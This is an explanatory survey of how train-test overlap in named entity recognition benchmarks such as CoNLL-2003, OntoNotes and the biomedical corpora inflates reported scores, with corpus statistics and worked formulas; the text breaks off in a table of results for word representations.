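# Train-test overlap in named entity recognition benchmarks and how it inflates reported performance

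## What named entity benchmarks test and how they are split

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a type. In news, the usual types are people, places and organizations. In biomedical articles, they include diseases, drugs and genes. Search engines and text summarizers use the results, as do programs that collect facts from scientific papers, such as which drugs interact.

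Researchers compare named entity recognition systems on benchmarks, which are collections of text where people have marked the names by hand. A system trains on one part of the collection and is tested on another. The two parts contain different sentences, but many of the same names can appear in both. A system can therefore get some of its score by recalling names from its training data, and the score alone does not show how much. Researchers were already measuring this effect in the 1990s, when the benchmarks were new.

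### Names, tags and identifiers

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) illustrates named entity recognition with the news sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains an organization (U.N.), a person (Ekeus) and a location (Baghdad). For each name, a system must give the span, meaning the exact words it covers, and the type. Biomedical sentences work the same way. In "Lidocaine can cause heart arrest", "Lidocaine" is a chemical and the two-word span "heart arrest" is a disease.

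Most systems do this by tagging each word. The first word of a name gets the tag B (beginning), any later words in the name get I (inside), and words outside names get O. B and I tags also include the entity type, so the five words of the Lidocaine sentence are tagged B-Chemical, O, O, B-Disease and I-Disease. The CoNLL-2003 files encode the same spans with an older variant, in which a name normally starts with I and gets an initial B only if it directly follows another name of the same type.

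Names in a text can be counted by mention, surface form or concept. A mention is one occurrence of a name, with its span and type. A surface form is the exact string of characters used for the name. A concept identifier is the code that a terminology, such as Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) in biomedicine, gives to one concept and all its synonyms. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2022) gives the example of Motrin and ibuprofen, two very different surface forms of one drug. An abstract with "Motrin" twice and "ibuprofen" once has three mentions, two surface forms and one concept.

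In real data, the numbers of mentions, distinct surface forms and concepts differ widely. *A method for named entity normalization in biomedical articles* counts 960 mentions in the test set of NCBI-disease, a widely used disease benchmark, but only 427 distinct surface forms and 203 concept identifiers. The disease terminology that *DNorm* uses for the same corpus lists an average of 5.72 names per concept, so a text can easily use a synonym that no training sentence contains.

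Recognition requires only finding a mention's span and type. Assigning its identifier is a separate task, called linking or normalization, which *DNorm* performs after another program has located the disease mentions. A recognition system that marks "Motrin" as a drug is correct even if it can't tell that Motrin is ibuprofen. Identifiers still help in studying recognition, because they show whether a test name with a new spelling belongs to a concept that the training set already covers.

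### Precision, recall and F1

The standard scores count whole names, not words. Precision is the share of the system's proposed names that are correct. Recall is the share of the names in the text that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The CoNLL-2003 evaluation, like most later ones, counts a proposed name as correct only if both its span and its type match the annotation exactly.

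For example, a system might propose eight mentions in a test text where annotators marked ten. Six match exactly, one covers only "dystonia" where the annotators marked "tardive dystonia", and one is an ordinary word. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. The boundary error counts as two errors, a wrong proposal and a missed mention.

Human annotators do not always agree on entity boundaries. In *BioCreative V CDR task corpus* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2016), two people annotated each article independently, and their annotations counted as agreeing only when both the span and the identifier matched. Agreement was 87.5% for diseases and 96.1% for chemicals, and 28% of the disease disagreements were about boundaries.

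Each mention counts separately toward the score, so a name that occurs twenty times in the test set has twenty times the weight of a name that occurs once. Names that are frequent in the test set are often frequent in the training set too.

### The corpora

Eight corpora supply most of the evidence on overlap. Four contain general text:

- CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories from 1996, with people, locations, organizations and a class for miscellaneous names. It also has a German part.
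- OntoNotes covers newswire, magazines, broadcasts, weblogs and telephone conversations, in English, Chinese and Arabic.
- ACE 2005 has a similar range of genres and adds Usenet newsgroups. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, found no public division into training and test sets, and drew a random third of it for testing.
- WNUT 2017 is the exception in its design: Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, built it around unusual, previously unseen names in noisy text such as tweets.

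The other four come from PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts:

- NCBI-disease, which the *NCBI disease corpus* (2014) paper introduced, has 793 abstracts with 6,892 disease mentions and 790 concepts.
- BC5CDR, the corpus of Li and colleagues, has 1,500 abstracts with diseases and chemicals, each with a MeSH identifier.
- BC2GM has 20,000 single sentences with the names of genes and proteins. Its 5,000 test sentences had been in reserve since an earlier competition, according to the *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition*.
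- MedMentions is the broadest. Mohan and Li (2019), in *MedMentions*, had annotators mark 352,496 mentions in 4,392 abstracts and link them to the Unified Medical Language System, a terminology of about 3.2 million concepts. It remains in use: *En-ViMedNER* (2026) is an English-Vietnamese corpus that derives from it.

### Training, development and test sets

A benchmark normally has a training set, a development set and a test set. The system learns from the labels in the training set. Researchers use the development set to choose settings, such as how long to train. They keep the test set aside until the end, then publish the system's score on it. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder kept development and test data separate so that nobody would tune a system to the test data.

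The effect of a random split depends a good deal on whether it assigns sentences or whole documents. A sentence-level split can put two sentences from one article on opposite sides. Augenstein and colleagues point out that a document is likely to repeat its names because it is about one story, so a sentence-level split can easily put the same name on both sides. A document-level split keeps every article whole, which avoids this source of overlap. Mohan and Li split MedMentions this way, with 60% of the abstracts for training and 20% each for development and test. BC2GM consists of separate sentences, and its usual split into 12,500, 2,500 and 5,000 is by sentence. *Advancing entity recognition in biomedicine via instruction tuning of large language models* also uses this split.

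A benchmark can also be split by date. In CoNLL-2003, the English training and development data come from ten days at the end of August 1996, and the test data come from December of that year. The German training, development and test data all come from a single week. A gap of a few months introduces some new names, but the names of countries and large companies hardly change.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the training, development and test sets of BC5CDR similar. They drew 1,400 of the 1,500 articles at random from an existing collection. For the remaining 100, all in the test set, they used a similarity score to select newer articles that were about as close to the training and development articles as those are to one another. They wanted the sets to have similar word distributions, which makes it more likely that the sets also contain similar names.

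When the test text comes from the same source as the training text, the test score is a fair estimate of how the system will do on more text from that source, such as the rest of the same archive. The score is weaker evidence of how well the system recognizes names in general, or how it will do on next year's articles. A document-level random split guarantees that the test sentences are new, but the names in them may also appear in the training text.

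Suppose that six of the ten mentions in the earlier example are seen, meaning that their surface form occurs as a labeled name in the training set, and that the other four are unseen. The system found five of the six seen mentions and one of the four unseen ones, so its recall is 83% on seen mentions and 25% on unseen mentions, while the published figure is 60%. On text where nine mentions in ten are seen, the same system would have a recall of 77.5% if it did as well on each group as before. Precision is harder to divide this way, since a wrong proposal may not correspond to any real mention.

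### Four families of systems

Systems differ in how they could recognize a name that is absent from their training data.

Dictionary lookup marks every string in the text that appears on a list of names, so it cannot find any other name. Older statistical taggers, many of them conditional random fields, learn weights for clues such as capital letters, word endings and neighboring words, and choose the most probable sequence of tags. Fine-tuned language models, such as BERT and its biomedical counterpart BioBERT, learn first from large amounts of unlabeled text and then from the benchmark's labeled sentences. Prompted large language models receive the task as a written instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and write out the names, often without training on the benchmark's labels.

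Dictionary lookup is the weakest of these methods in practical use, but it is a very useful baseline. When its dictionary contains only the names labeled in the training set, its score measures how much of a benchmark a system can solve by memorizing those names.

### Name lists in the 1990s

In 1997 Palmer and Day measured train-test overlap in newswire text in six languages in *A Statistical Profile of the Named Entity Task*. They split each collection at random, leaving about 450 names of people, places and organizations in each test set. They then computed mention coverage, which is the share of test mentions, counting repeats, that also occur in the training set. Coverage was 21.2% for English, 23.6% for French, 48.1% for Spanish, 59.2% for Japanese, 61.3% for Portuguese and 73.2% for Chinese.

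Differences between the languages explain only part of that range. The Chinese articles were very uniform in topic, and three common words for China made up a fifth of all their location mentions. The English articles came from several months of the *Wall Street Journal* and dealt with many subjects. Coverage also varied by type of name. In English, it was 42.7% for locations but 13.3% for people.

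Palmer and Day then estimated the minimum recall that any system should reach. The task then also included dates and amounts of money, and they assumed that a few simple patterns would catch 95% of these. For proper names, they assumed only memorization. The resulting minimum ranged from 34.5% for French to 71.8% for Chinese. They concluded that equal scores on different corpora may not be comparable, and that evaluators should look at how far a system scores above this minimum.

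In *Named Entity Recognition without Gazetteers*, Mikheev, Moens and Grover (1999) asked how well a system could do without lists of names, or gazetteers. Many developers then considered large gazetteers necessary. Mikheev and colleagues objected that such lists could never be complete, since the United States alone had an estimated 1.5 million surnames, and that a list cannot show whether "Washington" is a person or a place. Their system relied on evidence inside the name, such as "Ltd", and around it, such as "shares in" or "director of". Once it had identified a name in a clear context, it looked for other occurrences in the same article.

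They tested it on news articles from the Message Understanding Conference, a competition in extracting information from text. For comparison, they ran a plain lookup using the names from 200 training articles.

| Type of name | Lookup of training names | Full system without lists | Full system with large lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 49 / 75 | 86 / 85 | 90 / 93 |
| People | 26 / 92 | 90 / 95 | 96 / 98 |
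| Locations | 76 / 93 | 46 / 59 | 95 / 94 |

*Recall / precision in percent, from Mikheev and colleagues. The lookup ran on 100 test articles, the full system on 70 of them.*

The system recognized people and organizations mostly from context. It found 90% of the people without any list, while lookup found 26%. Locations depended more on lists, because writers rarely explain a place that their readers know, and a phrase like "a Hamburg hospital" gives little sign that Hamburg is a city, since "a Catholic hospital" has the same form. Adding a list of about 200 countries and continents, plus the planets, raised recall on locations from 46% to 85%. Remembering common names is therefore a legitimate part of named entity recognition, but a single score combines it with the ability to recognize new names, in proportions that vary between test sets.

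The organizers of CoNLL-2003 included a lookup baseline in their results. It marked a name only if the name had appeared in the training data with a single type, so it could not recognize new names. On the English test set it reached an F1 of 59.6, about two thirds of the best system's 88.8 and just below the 60.2 of the weakest of the sixteen competing systems. On the German test set, the baseline reached 30.3 and the best system 72.4.

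## How many names and concepts the training and test sets share

The lookup baseline in CoNLL-2003 gives only a rough idea of how many test names a system could know from training, because incorrect predictions lower its score. Several research groups have instead compared the labels in the training and test sets directly. Their figures for the same benchmark can differ by tens of percentage points, mostly because they count different things.

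### What counts as shared

Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, count overlap at four levels:

- All words: the whole vocabulary of the texts, including ordinary words.
- Words inside names: if the training set has "tardive dystonia" and the test set has "acute dystonia", they share the word "dystonia".
- Exact names: the whole surface form must be the same, so those two names do not match.
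- Concept identifiers: "Motrin" in one set matches "ibuprofen" in the other.

In all nine corpora examined, overlap was highest for all words, lower for words inside names and lowest for exact names. Concept overlap has no fixed place in this order, because a test set full of new synonyms can share most of its concepts with the training set but few of its names.

Even for exact names, researchers use different matching rules. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, required matching names to have the same capitalization and entity type, so "Washington" as a place counts as unseen if the training set has it only as a person. Kim and Kang ignored capitalization and punctuation, which lets more names match. Taillé and colleagues also divided unseen mentions into partial matches and new mentions. A partial match shares at least one word,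 other than common words such as "of", with a training name of the same type. For example, a new first name with a known surname is a partial match. All other unseen mentions are new.

Repeats matter too: unlike mention coverage, some measures count each distinct name only once.

The count also depends on which data a system trains on. Kim and Kang compared the test names with the training set alone. They note that many biomedical researchers add the development set once they have chosen their settings, which can only raise the overlap. Some systems also train first on a second labeled corpus. In *A pre-training and self-training approach for biomedical named entity recognition*, Gao, Kotevska and colleagues (2021) found that one such corpus, MedMentions, contains 44.7% of the distinct names in NCBI-disease and 52.2% of the distinct disease names in BC5CDR, but only 10.5% of the distinct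 gene names in BC2GM.

### News and web text

Taillé and colleagues counted mentions in CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes and WNUT 2017. To make the corpora comparable, they converted the OntoNotes types to the four CoNLL-2003 types and dropped any without a counterpart.

| Type of name | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | OntoNotes test, CoNLL-2003 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 82% | 87% | 70% |
| Miscellaneous | 67% | 93% | 78% |
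| Organizations | 54% | 54% | 18% |
| People | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| All | 52% | 69% | 42% |

*Share of test mentions that occur in the training set with the same capitals and type, from Taillé and colleagues. In the last column, the test mentions come from OntoNotes and the training names from CoNLL-2003.*

In CoNLL-2003, 52% of the test mentions are seen, 20% are partial matches and 28% are new. In OntoNotes, 69% are seen and only 11% are new. WNUT 2017 has no seen mentions by design, but 12% of its mentions share a word with a training name.

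Overlap varies widely by entity type. The CoNLL-2003 test set has about as many people as locations, but 82% of the location mentions are seen in training, compared with only 14% of the person mentions. Another 43% of the person mentions are partial matches. The miscellaneous class has high coverage because many of its mentions come from a short list of terms. In CoNLL-2003 it includes adjectives such as "Italian", and in the converted OntoNotes it consists of languages and national, religious and political groups.

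*A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found that 58.4% of the 2,314 test mentions in ACE 2005 also occur in the training set. ACE annotators marked descriptions and pronouns as well as names, so "the president" and "he" can both be mentions. Since the same few pronouns occur in almost any text, the share for names alone is probably lower.

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, counted samples instead of mentions. A sample is one of the separate pieces of text, usually a sentence, that make up a dataset. They counted a test sample as contaminated if at least one of its names occurs in the training set with the same capitals and type. The share of contaminated test samples was:

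- 99% in NYT, a dataset of *New York Times* articles
- 83% in CoNLL04, a small news dataset
- 74% in GENIA, which consists of biomedical abstracts
- 70% in ACE 2005
- 50% in SciERC, which consists of scientific abstracts

These percentages are higher than the share of seen mentions would be, because a sample with several names counts as contaminated if only one of them matches. If each name had a 30% chance of being seen, independently of the others, a sample with four names would have a 76% chance of containing at least one seen name. Babl and colleagues point out that samples with more names are more likely to be contaminated. So their 70% for ACE 2005 is compatible with a lower share of seen mentions.

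Duplicate sentences and shared names are different problems, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured both in ten datasets in *Statistical dataset evaluation*. Their leakage ratio is the share of test instances, normally sentences, that also appear in the training or development set. Their unseen-entity ratio is the share of distinct test names that do not appear in the training set.

| Dataset | Leakage ratio | Unseen-entity ratio |
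|---|---|---|
| WNUT 2016 (English tweets) | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Weibo (Chinese microblogs) | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| WikiAnn (Chinese Wikipedia) | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| OntoNotes 5 (English) | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| MSRA (Chinese news) | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| PeopleDaily (Chinese news) | 0.00 | 0.22 |

*Seven of the ten datasets, from Wang and colleagues.*

Removing duplicate sentences does not remove shared names. PeopleDaily has almost no duplicate sentences, but 78% of its distinct test names also appear in the training set. Weibo has the most duplicates of the ten datasets, yet more than half of its test names do not appear in the training set.

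For CoNLL-2003, a ratio of 0.46 means that 54% of the distinct names are seen, slightly more than the 52% of mentions that Taillé and colleagues found. The share of mentions would normally be higher, because frequent names are the most likely to be seen and make up more of the mentions. The two groups probably matched names by different rules, so comparing datasets within each paper is safer than comparing figures between the papers.

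### Biomedical text

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) report in *Memorization vs. Generalization* that 2,308 of the 6,331 genes (36%) in the test set of BC2GM, the gene corpus, have an exact match in the training set. The total of 6,331 almost certainly counts mentions rather than distinct names, because Gao and colleagues list 6,325 test mentions for this corpus.

Elangovan and colleagues also measured partial similarity by comparing the words in each test name with those in every training name. They used cosine similarity, which runs here from 0 for no shared words to 100 for the same words in the same proportions. The best match for each test name averaged 70.8 for single words, 19.6 for two-word sequences and 5.4 for three-word sequences. Whole sentences averaged only 33.2 for single words, so by this measure the gene names in the two sets are much more alike than the sentences around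 them.

Elangovan and colleagues describe the 70.8 as a 70% overlap between gene names. The figure is an average similarity, but it is easy to misread as the share of names that match exactly, which is about half as large. Short names also reach high values easily, since a pair of two-word names scores 50 if they share one word.

Kim and Kang used the concept identifiers in NCBI-disease and BC5CDR to sort the test mentions into names that occur in the training set, new synonyms of concepts that occur there, and new names for new concepts. They call the abilities these groups require memorization, synonym generalization and concept generalization, respectively.

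| Test set | Mentions | Known name | New synonym | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 960 | 62.4% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 4,424 | 63.4% | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 5,385 | 61.2% | 9.5% | 29.4% |

*From Kim and Kang, with the validation and test columns exchanged for the reasons below.*

Kim and Kang print these figures in the validation columns, which appear to be swapped with the test columns. The "validation" totals of 960, 4,424 and 5,385 mentions match the test-set sizes that Gao and colleagues list. For NCBI-disease, *DNorm* also gives 960 test mentions and 787 development mentions, and 787 is the total in Kim and Kang's "test" column.

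Kim and Kang's results support the correction. On NCBI-disease, a dictionary of training names found 88.8% of the known names and none of the others, for an overall recall of 55.4%. That fits a test set with 62.4% known names, since 0.888 × 0.624 = 0.554. With the 65.4% in the column labeled as test, recall would have been 58.1%. The correction changes the shares of known names by only one to three percentage points. It has a larger effect on new concepts in NCBI-disease, whose share of test mentions rises from 10.3% to 17.2%.

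Somewhat more than 60% of the mentions in each of the three test sets are known names. Including new synonyms of known concepts raises the share to 83% for NCBI-disease, 84% for BC5CDR diseases and 71% for BC5CDR chemicals.

The share of new concepts depends partly on how Kim and Kang counted mentions that annotators coded as "unknown" for lack of a suitable identifier. If the name of such a mention was new, Kim and Kang counted its concept as new too, reasoning that unknown concepts in the two sets usually differ. Some of these mentions may still refer to a concept in the training set, so the true share of new concepts could be a little lower.

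### Coverage and Jaccard overlap

Leaman and colleagues measured overlap in a different way. They used Jaccard overlap, which ignores how often an item occurs:

Jaccard overlap = distinct items in both sets / distinct items in either set

Three of the nine corpora that Leaman and colleagues studied have very different profiles. JNLPBA is a set of 2,404 abstracts with names of genes, proteins and cells. The Jaccard overlap between its training and test sets is 35.9% for all words but only 6.6% for exact names. Leaman and colleagues conclude that systems cannot rely much on known names in JNLPBA, which may partly explain why scores on it are relatively low.

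CellLink consists of passages about cell populations. Its overlap is 27.9% for words inside names, 9.1% for exact names and 40.6% for concepts. The concept overlap is the highest of the six corpora with identifiers. Writers build names such as "resting CD4 memory T cells" from familiar parts, and CellLink has an average of 3.74 surface forms per concept. It therefore mainly tests whether a system can recognize new names for known concepts. These figures come from its training and development sets, the only labeled parts released so far.

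For NCBI-disease, the Jaccard overlap in concepts is 19.6%. Leaman and colleagues call this low and conclude that the corpus requires systems to handle new concepts. Kim and Kang find that 83% of the test mentions have a known name or concept. Both figures can be correct, though they seem to conflict, because Kim and Kang measure coverage, which can differ widely from Jaccard overlap.

Suppose a test set has 100 mentions. One name accounts for 60 of them, and 40 other names occur once each. The training set has 100 distinct names, including the frequent one but none of the other 40. Mention coverage is 60%, so a system that memorized the training names could find 60% of the test mentions. Jaccard overlap is 1/140, or 0.7%, because the two sets share one name out of 140 distinct names in all.

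Jaccard overlap also depends on the sizes of the sets. If the training set in the example had another 100 names, none of them in the test set, Jaccard overlap would fall to 0.4%. Coverage would still be 60%, and the test would be no harder.

The same thing happens in NCBI-disease, where *DNorm* lists 670 distinct concepts in the training set and 203 in the test set. Even if every test concept occurred in the training set, Jaccard overlap would be only 203/670, or 30%. If Leaman and colleagues compared the test set with the training set alone, an overlap of 19.6% means that about 143 concepts are shared, because 143 / (670 + 203 − 143) = 0.196. About 70% of the distinct test concepts would then be in the training set. The share is higher when every mention is counted, because frequent concepts are more likely than rare ones to be in the training set.

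NCBI-disease is therefore a weaker test of new concepts than its Jaccard overlap suggests. The 6.6% for JNLPBA may also understate how many test names appear in training. Gao and colleagues list 40,753 training mentions and 6,241 test mentions for JNLPBA, so the training set probably has several times as many distinct names. Even if every test name also appeared in training, the Jaccard overlap would then be fairly low. A high Jaccard overlap is easier to interpret. The 40.6% for CellLink means that at least 40.6% of the distinct concepts in each set also occur in the other.

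Precision, recall and F1 count every mention, so mention coverage better indicates how much of a score could come from memorization. Jaccard overlap is more useful for comparing the vocabularies of two sets.

### Why the same names recur

Some overlap is unavoidable, because a few names are very frequent. If a name makes up a share *p* of all mentions, and a training set has *n* mentions drawn independently from the same source, the probability that the name occurs in the training set is

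1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In a training set of 5,000 mentions, about the size of NCBI-disease's, a name that makes up one in 1,000 mentions has a 99% chance of appearing at least once. A name that makes up one in 100,000 has a 5% chance. So any sizeable training set will contain most of the frequent names, however carefully its builders keep its sentences separate from the test set's.

Documents in one corpus also tend to share topics. *CoNLL#* (2024), a corrected version of the CoNLL-2003 test set, groups the articles under sports, the economy and world events. Articles on these subjects mention the same countries, teams and institutions month after month. Leaman and colleagues found that congenital and hereditary diseases account for 23% of the mentions in NCBI-disease and tumors for 14%. Disorders caused by chemicals account for 5.8% of the disease mentions in BC5CDR but only 0.05%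 in NCBI-disease. A system trained and tested on the same corpus gets the same selection of diseases both times.

Coverage can also be high when the sources are varied. The BC5CDR abstracts come from 703 journals and span almost five decades, yet their coverage is about the same as that of NCBI-disease. Part of the reason may be that BC5CDR's training and test sets were deliberately made similar.

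Random splits add to the overlap, especially when they divide a document between the training and test sets, because the same names recur within a document. The average BC5CDR abstract has 19.5 mentions but only 9.4 distinct names. In CRAFT, a corpus of full articles, the averages are 1,027 mentions and 242 distinct names.

Elangovan and colleagues measured the effect of splitting documents between the training and test sets in AIMed, a dataset of protein interactions. With a random split, the average similarity between test and training texts was 97 for single words and 73 for three-word sequences. When they kept each document in one set, these fell to 67 and 21. AIMed is an extreme case because it repeats a sentence for each pair of proteins in it, so a random split can put the same sentence in both sets. Named entity datasets normally list a sentence only once.

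Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder took the English training and test texts of CoNLL-2003 from different months, so random splitting cannot explain why 52% of the test mentions are seen in training. Babl and colleagues see random splitting as the main source of contamination and assume, wrongly for the English part, that CoNLL-2003 used it too. The German texts all came from a single week but had a much lower lookup baseline than the English ones, which suggests that closeness in time does not guarantee high overlap.

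Taillé and colleagues' comparison between corpora helps to separate these causes. CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes come from different sources, and no random split connects them. The OntoNotes training names cover 69% of the OntoNotes test mentions, and the CoNLL-2003 training names still cover 42%. Coverage falls from 87% to 70% for locations, from 54% to 18% for organizations, and from 49% to 16% for people. Most of the overlap in place names therefore seems to come from places that are in the news everywhere, while most of the overlap in people and organizations is specific to one source. The difference in size between the two training sets may also explain some of the drop.

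Taillé and colleagues consider the overlap in the standard benchmarks unrealistic because a system in practical use has to process far more text than it was trained on. More text brings in more distinct names but also repeats the frequent ones, so the expected share of mentions seen in training stays the same as long as the text comes from the same source and period. That share falls when the source, subject or period changes. For example, the names in the CoNLL-2003 training set cover 26% of the locations, 8% of the organizations and 1% of the people in WNUT 2017, which contains tweets and online comments.

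## Scores for seen and unseen names in news and web text

How much repeated names add to a score depends on their share of the test set and on how much better a system does on seen mentions than on unseen ones. Several groups have scored the two kinds of mention separately, mostly in news text.

### How overlap raises recall

Every mention in a test set is either seen or unseen, so overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each group. If *s* is the share of mentions that are seen, then

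recall = *s* × seen recall + (1 − *s*) × unseen recall

Inflation is overall recall minus unseen recall, which gives

inflation in recall = *s* × (seen recall − unseen recall)

For example, a system might find 95% of seen mentions and 75% of unseen ones:

| Share of mentions seen | Overall recall | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0 |
| 20% | 79% | 4 |
| 50% | 85% | 10 |
| 80% | 91% | 16 |

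The system is the same in every row, and only the mix of names differs. A different mix can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A finds 95% of seen mentions and 70% of unseen ones, while system B finds 90% and 78%. If 80% of the mentions are seen, A has the higher overall recall, at 90.0% to B's 87.6%. If only 20% are seen, B leads with 80.4% to A's 75.0%.

The formula is exact for any one test set. Using it to predict recall on another text assumes that recall within each group stays the same. This assumption is often wrong because a text with different names usually differs in other ways too.

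Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, published the figures needed to apply the formula to real systems. They trained five neural taggers on English, Spanish and Dutch text and measured recall on all mentions and on unseen ones. A mention counted as seen only if the training set contained the same name with the same capitalization and entity type. They do not report recall on seen mentions, but it can be calculated from the other figures. On OntoNotes, for example, BERT's seen recall is (89.84 − 0.303 × 79.97) / 0.697, or 94.1%.

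| Test set | Mentions seen | Recall, all | Recall, unseen | Recall, seen | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoNLL (corrected CoNLL-2003) | 52.4% | 92.4% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 4.4 |
| CoNLL-2002 Dutch | 45.4% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 97.7% | 5.0 |
| CoNLL-2002 Spanish | 60.4% | 88.9% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 5.8 |
| OntoNotes | 69.7% | 89.8% | 80.0% | 94.1% | 9.9 |

*Results for BERT. The last two columns follow from the figures of Tu and Lignos.*

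Inflation on OntoNotes is more than twice that on ReCoNLL, and OntoNotes' larger share of seen mentions explains only part of the difference. With ReCoNLL's share, inflation on OntoNotes would still be 7.4 points, because the gap in BERT's recall between seen and unseen mentions is wider on OntoNotes. OntoNotes also labels dates, percentages and amounts of money, so some of its unseen mentions are numbers rather than names.

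Having seen a name in training is less useful when its type depends on the sentence, as with "Boston", which can be a city or a sports team. In Tu and Lignos's tests on OntoNotes, BERT found 94.1% of all mentions whose words had occurred as a name in the training set, but only 85.6% of those whose names could have more than one type.

### Three older taggers on seven corpora

Augenstein and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2017. They used news from CoNLL-2003 and the Message Understanding Conference, the mixed genres of ACE and OntoNotes, and three collections of tweets. Dividing ACE and OntoNotes by genre gave them 19 test sets in all. They kept only names of people, locations and organizations, and trained each tagger separately on each corpus.

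The three taggers date from 2005 to 2011 and learn in different ways. CRFsuite is a conditional random field that uses only features from the labeled training text. Stanford NER is also a conditional random field, but its developers had tuned its features on CoNLL-2003. SENNA is a neural network that starts from word representations learned from large amounts of unlabeled text.

Augenstein and colleagues report an average F1 of 76.74 on seen names and 53.76 on unseen names, a gap of 23 points. These averages are wrong because seven of SENNA's 19 scores for unseen names in the detailed results are exact copies of Stanford NER's scores for seen names. The summary row in the journal version, Augenstein (2017), has averages of 79.55 and 50.72, a gap of 29 points. That row seems to come from the correct scores, since its SENNA average for unseen names is 58.1, while the scores with the copies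 average 67.2.

| Tagger | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | F1, seen | F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFsuite | 67.2 | 37.3 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| Stanford NER | 78.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 48.5 |
| SENNA | 74.4 | 51.9 | 79.9 | 58.1 |

*Averages over 19 test sets, from the summary row of Augenstein and colleagues.*

SENNA did worse than Stanford NER on seen names but clearly better on unseen ones, probably because of its word representations. Most of the gap between seen and unseen names was in recall. The average scores are low partly because many of the corpora are small, and one of the Twitter collections had only 321 names for training. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, Stanford NER reached an F1 of 95.1 on seen names and 82.7 on unseen ones.

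Augenstein and colleagues also ran a lookup that gave each name from the training data its most frequent label. They found that the lookup's F1 predicted the taggers' performance well, and concluded that memorization, or something like it, accounts for a large part of that performance. The lookup had its highest F1, 45.1, on the CoNLL-2003 development set, where all three taggers also did best, with 90 to 92. On the smallest Twitter collection, the lookup scored 9.9 and the taggers 17 to 32.

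Tagger scores do not always rise with the lookup score. On another Twitter collection, the lookup scored only 11.4 but the taggers scored 68 to 71. On ACE newswire, the lookup scored 38.2 but the taggers scored only 50 to 52. Across the 19 test sets, the correlation between the F1 of the lookup and that of Stanford NER works out at 0.58, so the lookup accounts for about a third of the variation. The share of words that belong to names does about as well, with a correlation of 0.57 reported by Augenstein and colleagues.

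The lookup is therefore a rough guide to which corpora are easy. But the correlation does not show that the taggers memorize names, because a corpus with many repeated names may also have more regular sentences or more training data.

### Similar gaps with different overlap

The formula implies that a system can have the same gap between seen and unseen mentions on two datasets but much more inflation on one of them. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*. They tested systems that find entities and the relations between them, and scored the entities separately. One system, SpERT, builds on BERT or, for scientific text, on a version of BERT trained on scientific papers.

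| Dataset | Mentions seen | F1, seen | F1, unseen | F1, all | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 | 82% | 89.4 | 74.2 | 86.8 | 12.6 |
| CoNLL04 | 50% | 95.4 | 81.2 | 88.3 | 7.1 |
| SciERC | 23% | 78.5 | 64.2 | 67.6 | 3.4 |

*Entity scores of SpERT, from the 2021 paper by Taillé and colleagues. Inflation is the difference between the last two F1 scores.*

The gap between scores on seen and unseen mentions is 14 or 15 points on all three datasets, but inflation falls from 12.6 to 3.4 points as the share of seen mentions falls. Multiplying the gap by that share predicts the inflation to within 0.2 points on each dataset, even though F1, unlike recall, is not an exact weighted average.

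Overlap explains only part of the difference between the datasets. SpERT's overall F1 is 19 points lower on SciERC than on ACE 2005. If 82% of the SciERC mentions were seen, as in ACE 2005, SpERT's F1 on SciERC would rise to about 76, closing eight of the 19 points. SciERC is harder for other reasons, since SpERT does worse there on both seen and unseen mentions.

The 82% figure for ACE 2005 includes many pronouns and common nouns, such as "it" and "people", and is much higher than the 58.4% that Lin and colleagues found. One possible reason is that ACE marks both a full phrase and its main word, and single words recur more often than phrases.

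These common words also show that models do more than memorize seen mentions. Taillé and colleagues tested a lookup that gave every training name its most frequent label. It reached an F1 of 86.0 on the seen mentions of CoNLL04, which are mostly proper names, but only 59.2 on those of ACE 2005, because "it" can have any type and usually has no label. SpERT reached 89.4 on the same ACE 2005 mentions. Most of that 30-point lead must come from using the sentence, because the lookup already contains all the training names.

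### Differences that overlap can hide

If two systems have the same recall on seen mentions, their difference in overall recall is (1 − *s*) times their difference on unseen mentions, where *s* is the share of mentions that are seen. When 80% of mentions are seen, a 10-point advantage on unseen mentions raises overall recall by only two points.

Taillé and colleagues found this pattern in F1 scores in a 2020 comparison of six word representations, each fed into the same kind of tagger. GloVe gives a word the same representation in every sentence. BERT, ELMo and Flair are contextual, so "Washington" gets one representation in "Washington said" and another in "flew to Washington". ELMo can also run without its contextual part, which makes it possible to measure how much context helps.

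| Representation | CoNLL-2003, exact | New | All | OntoNotes, exact | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.7 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 93.5 |
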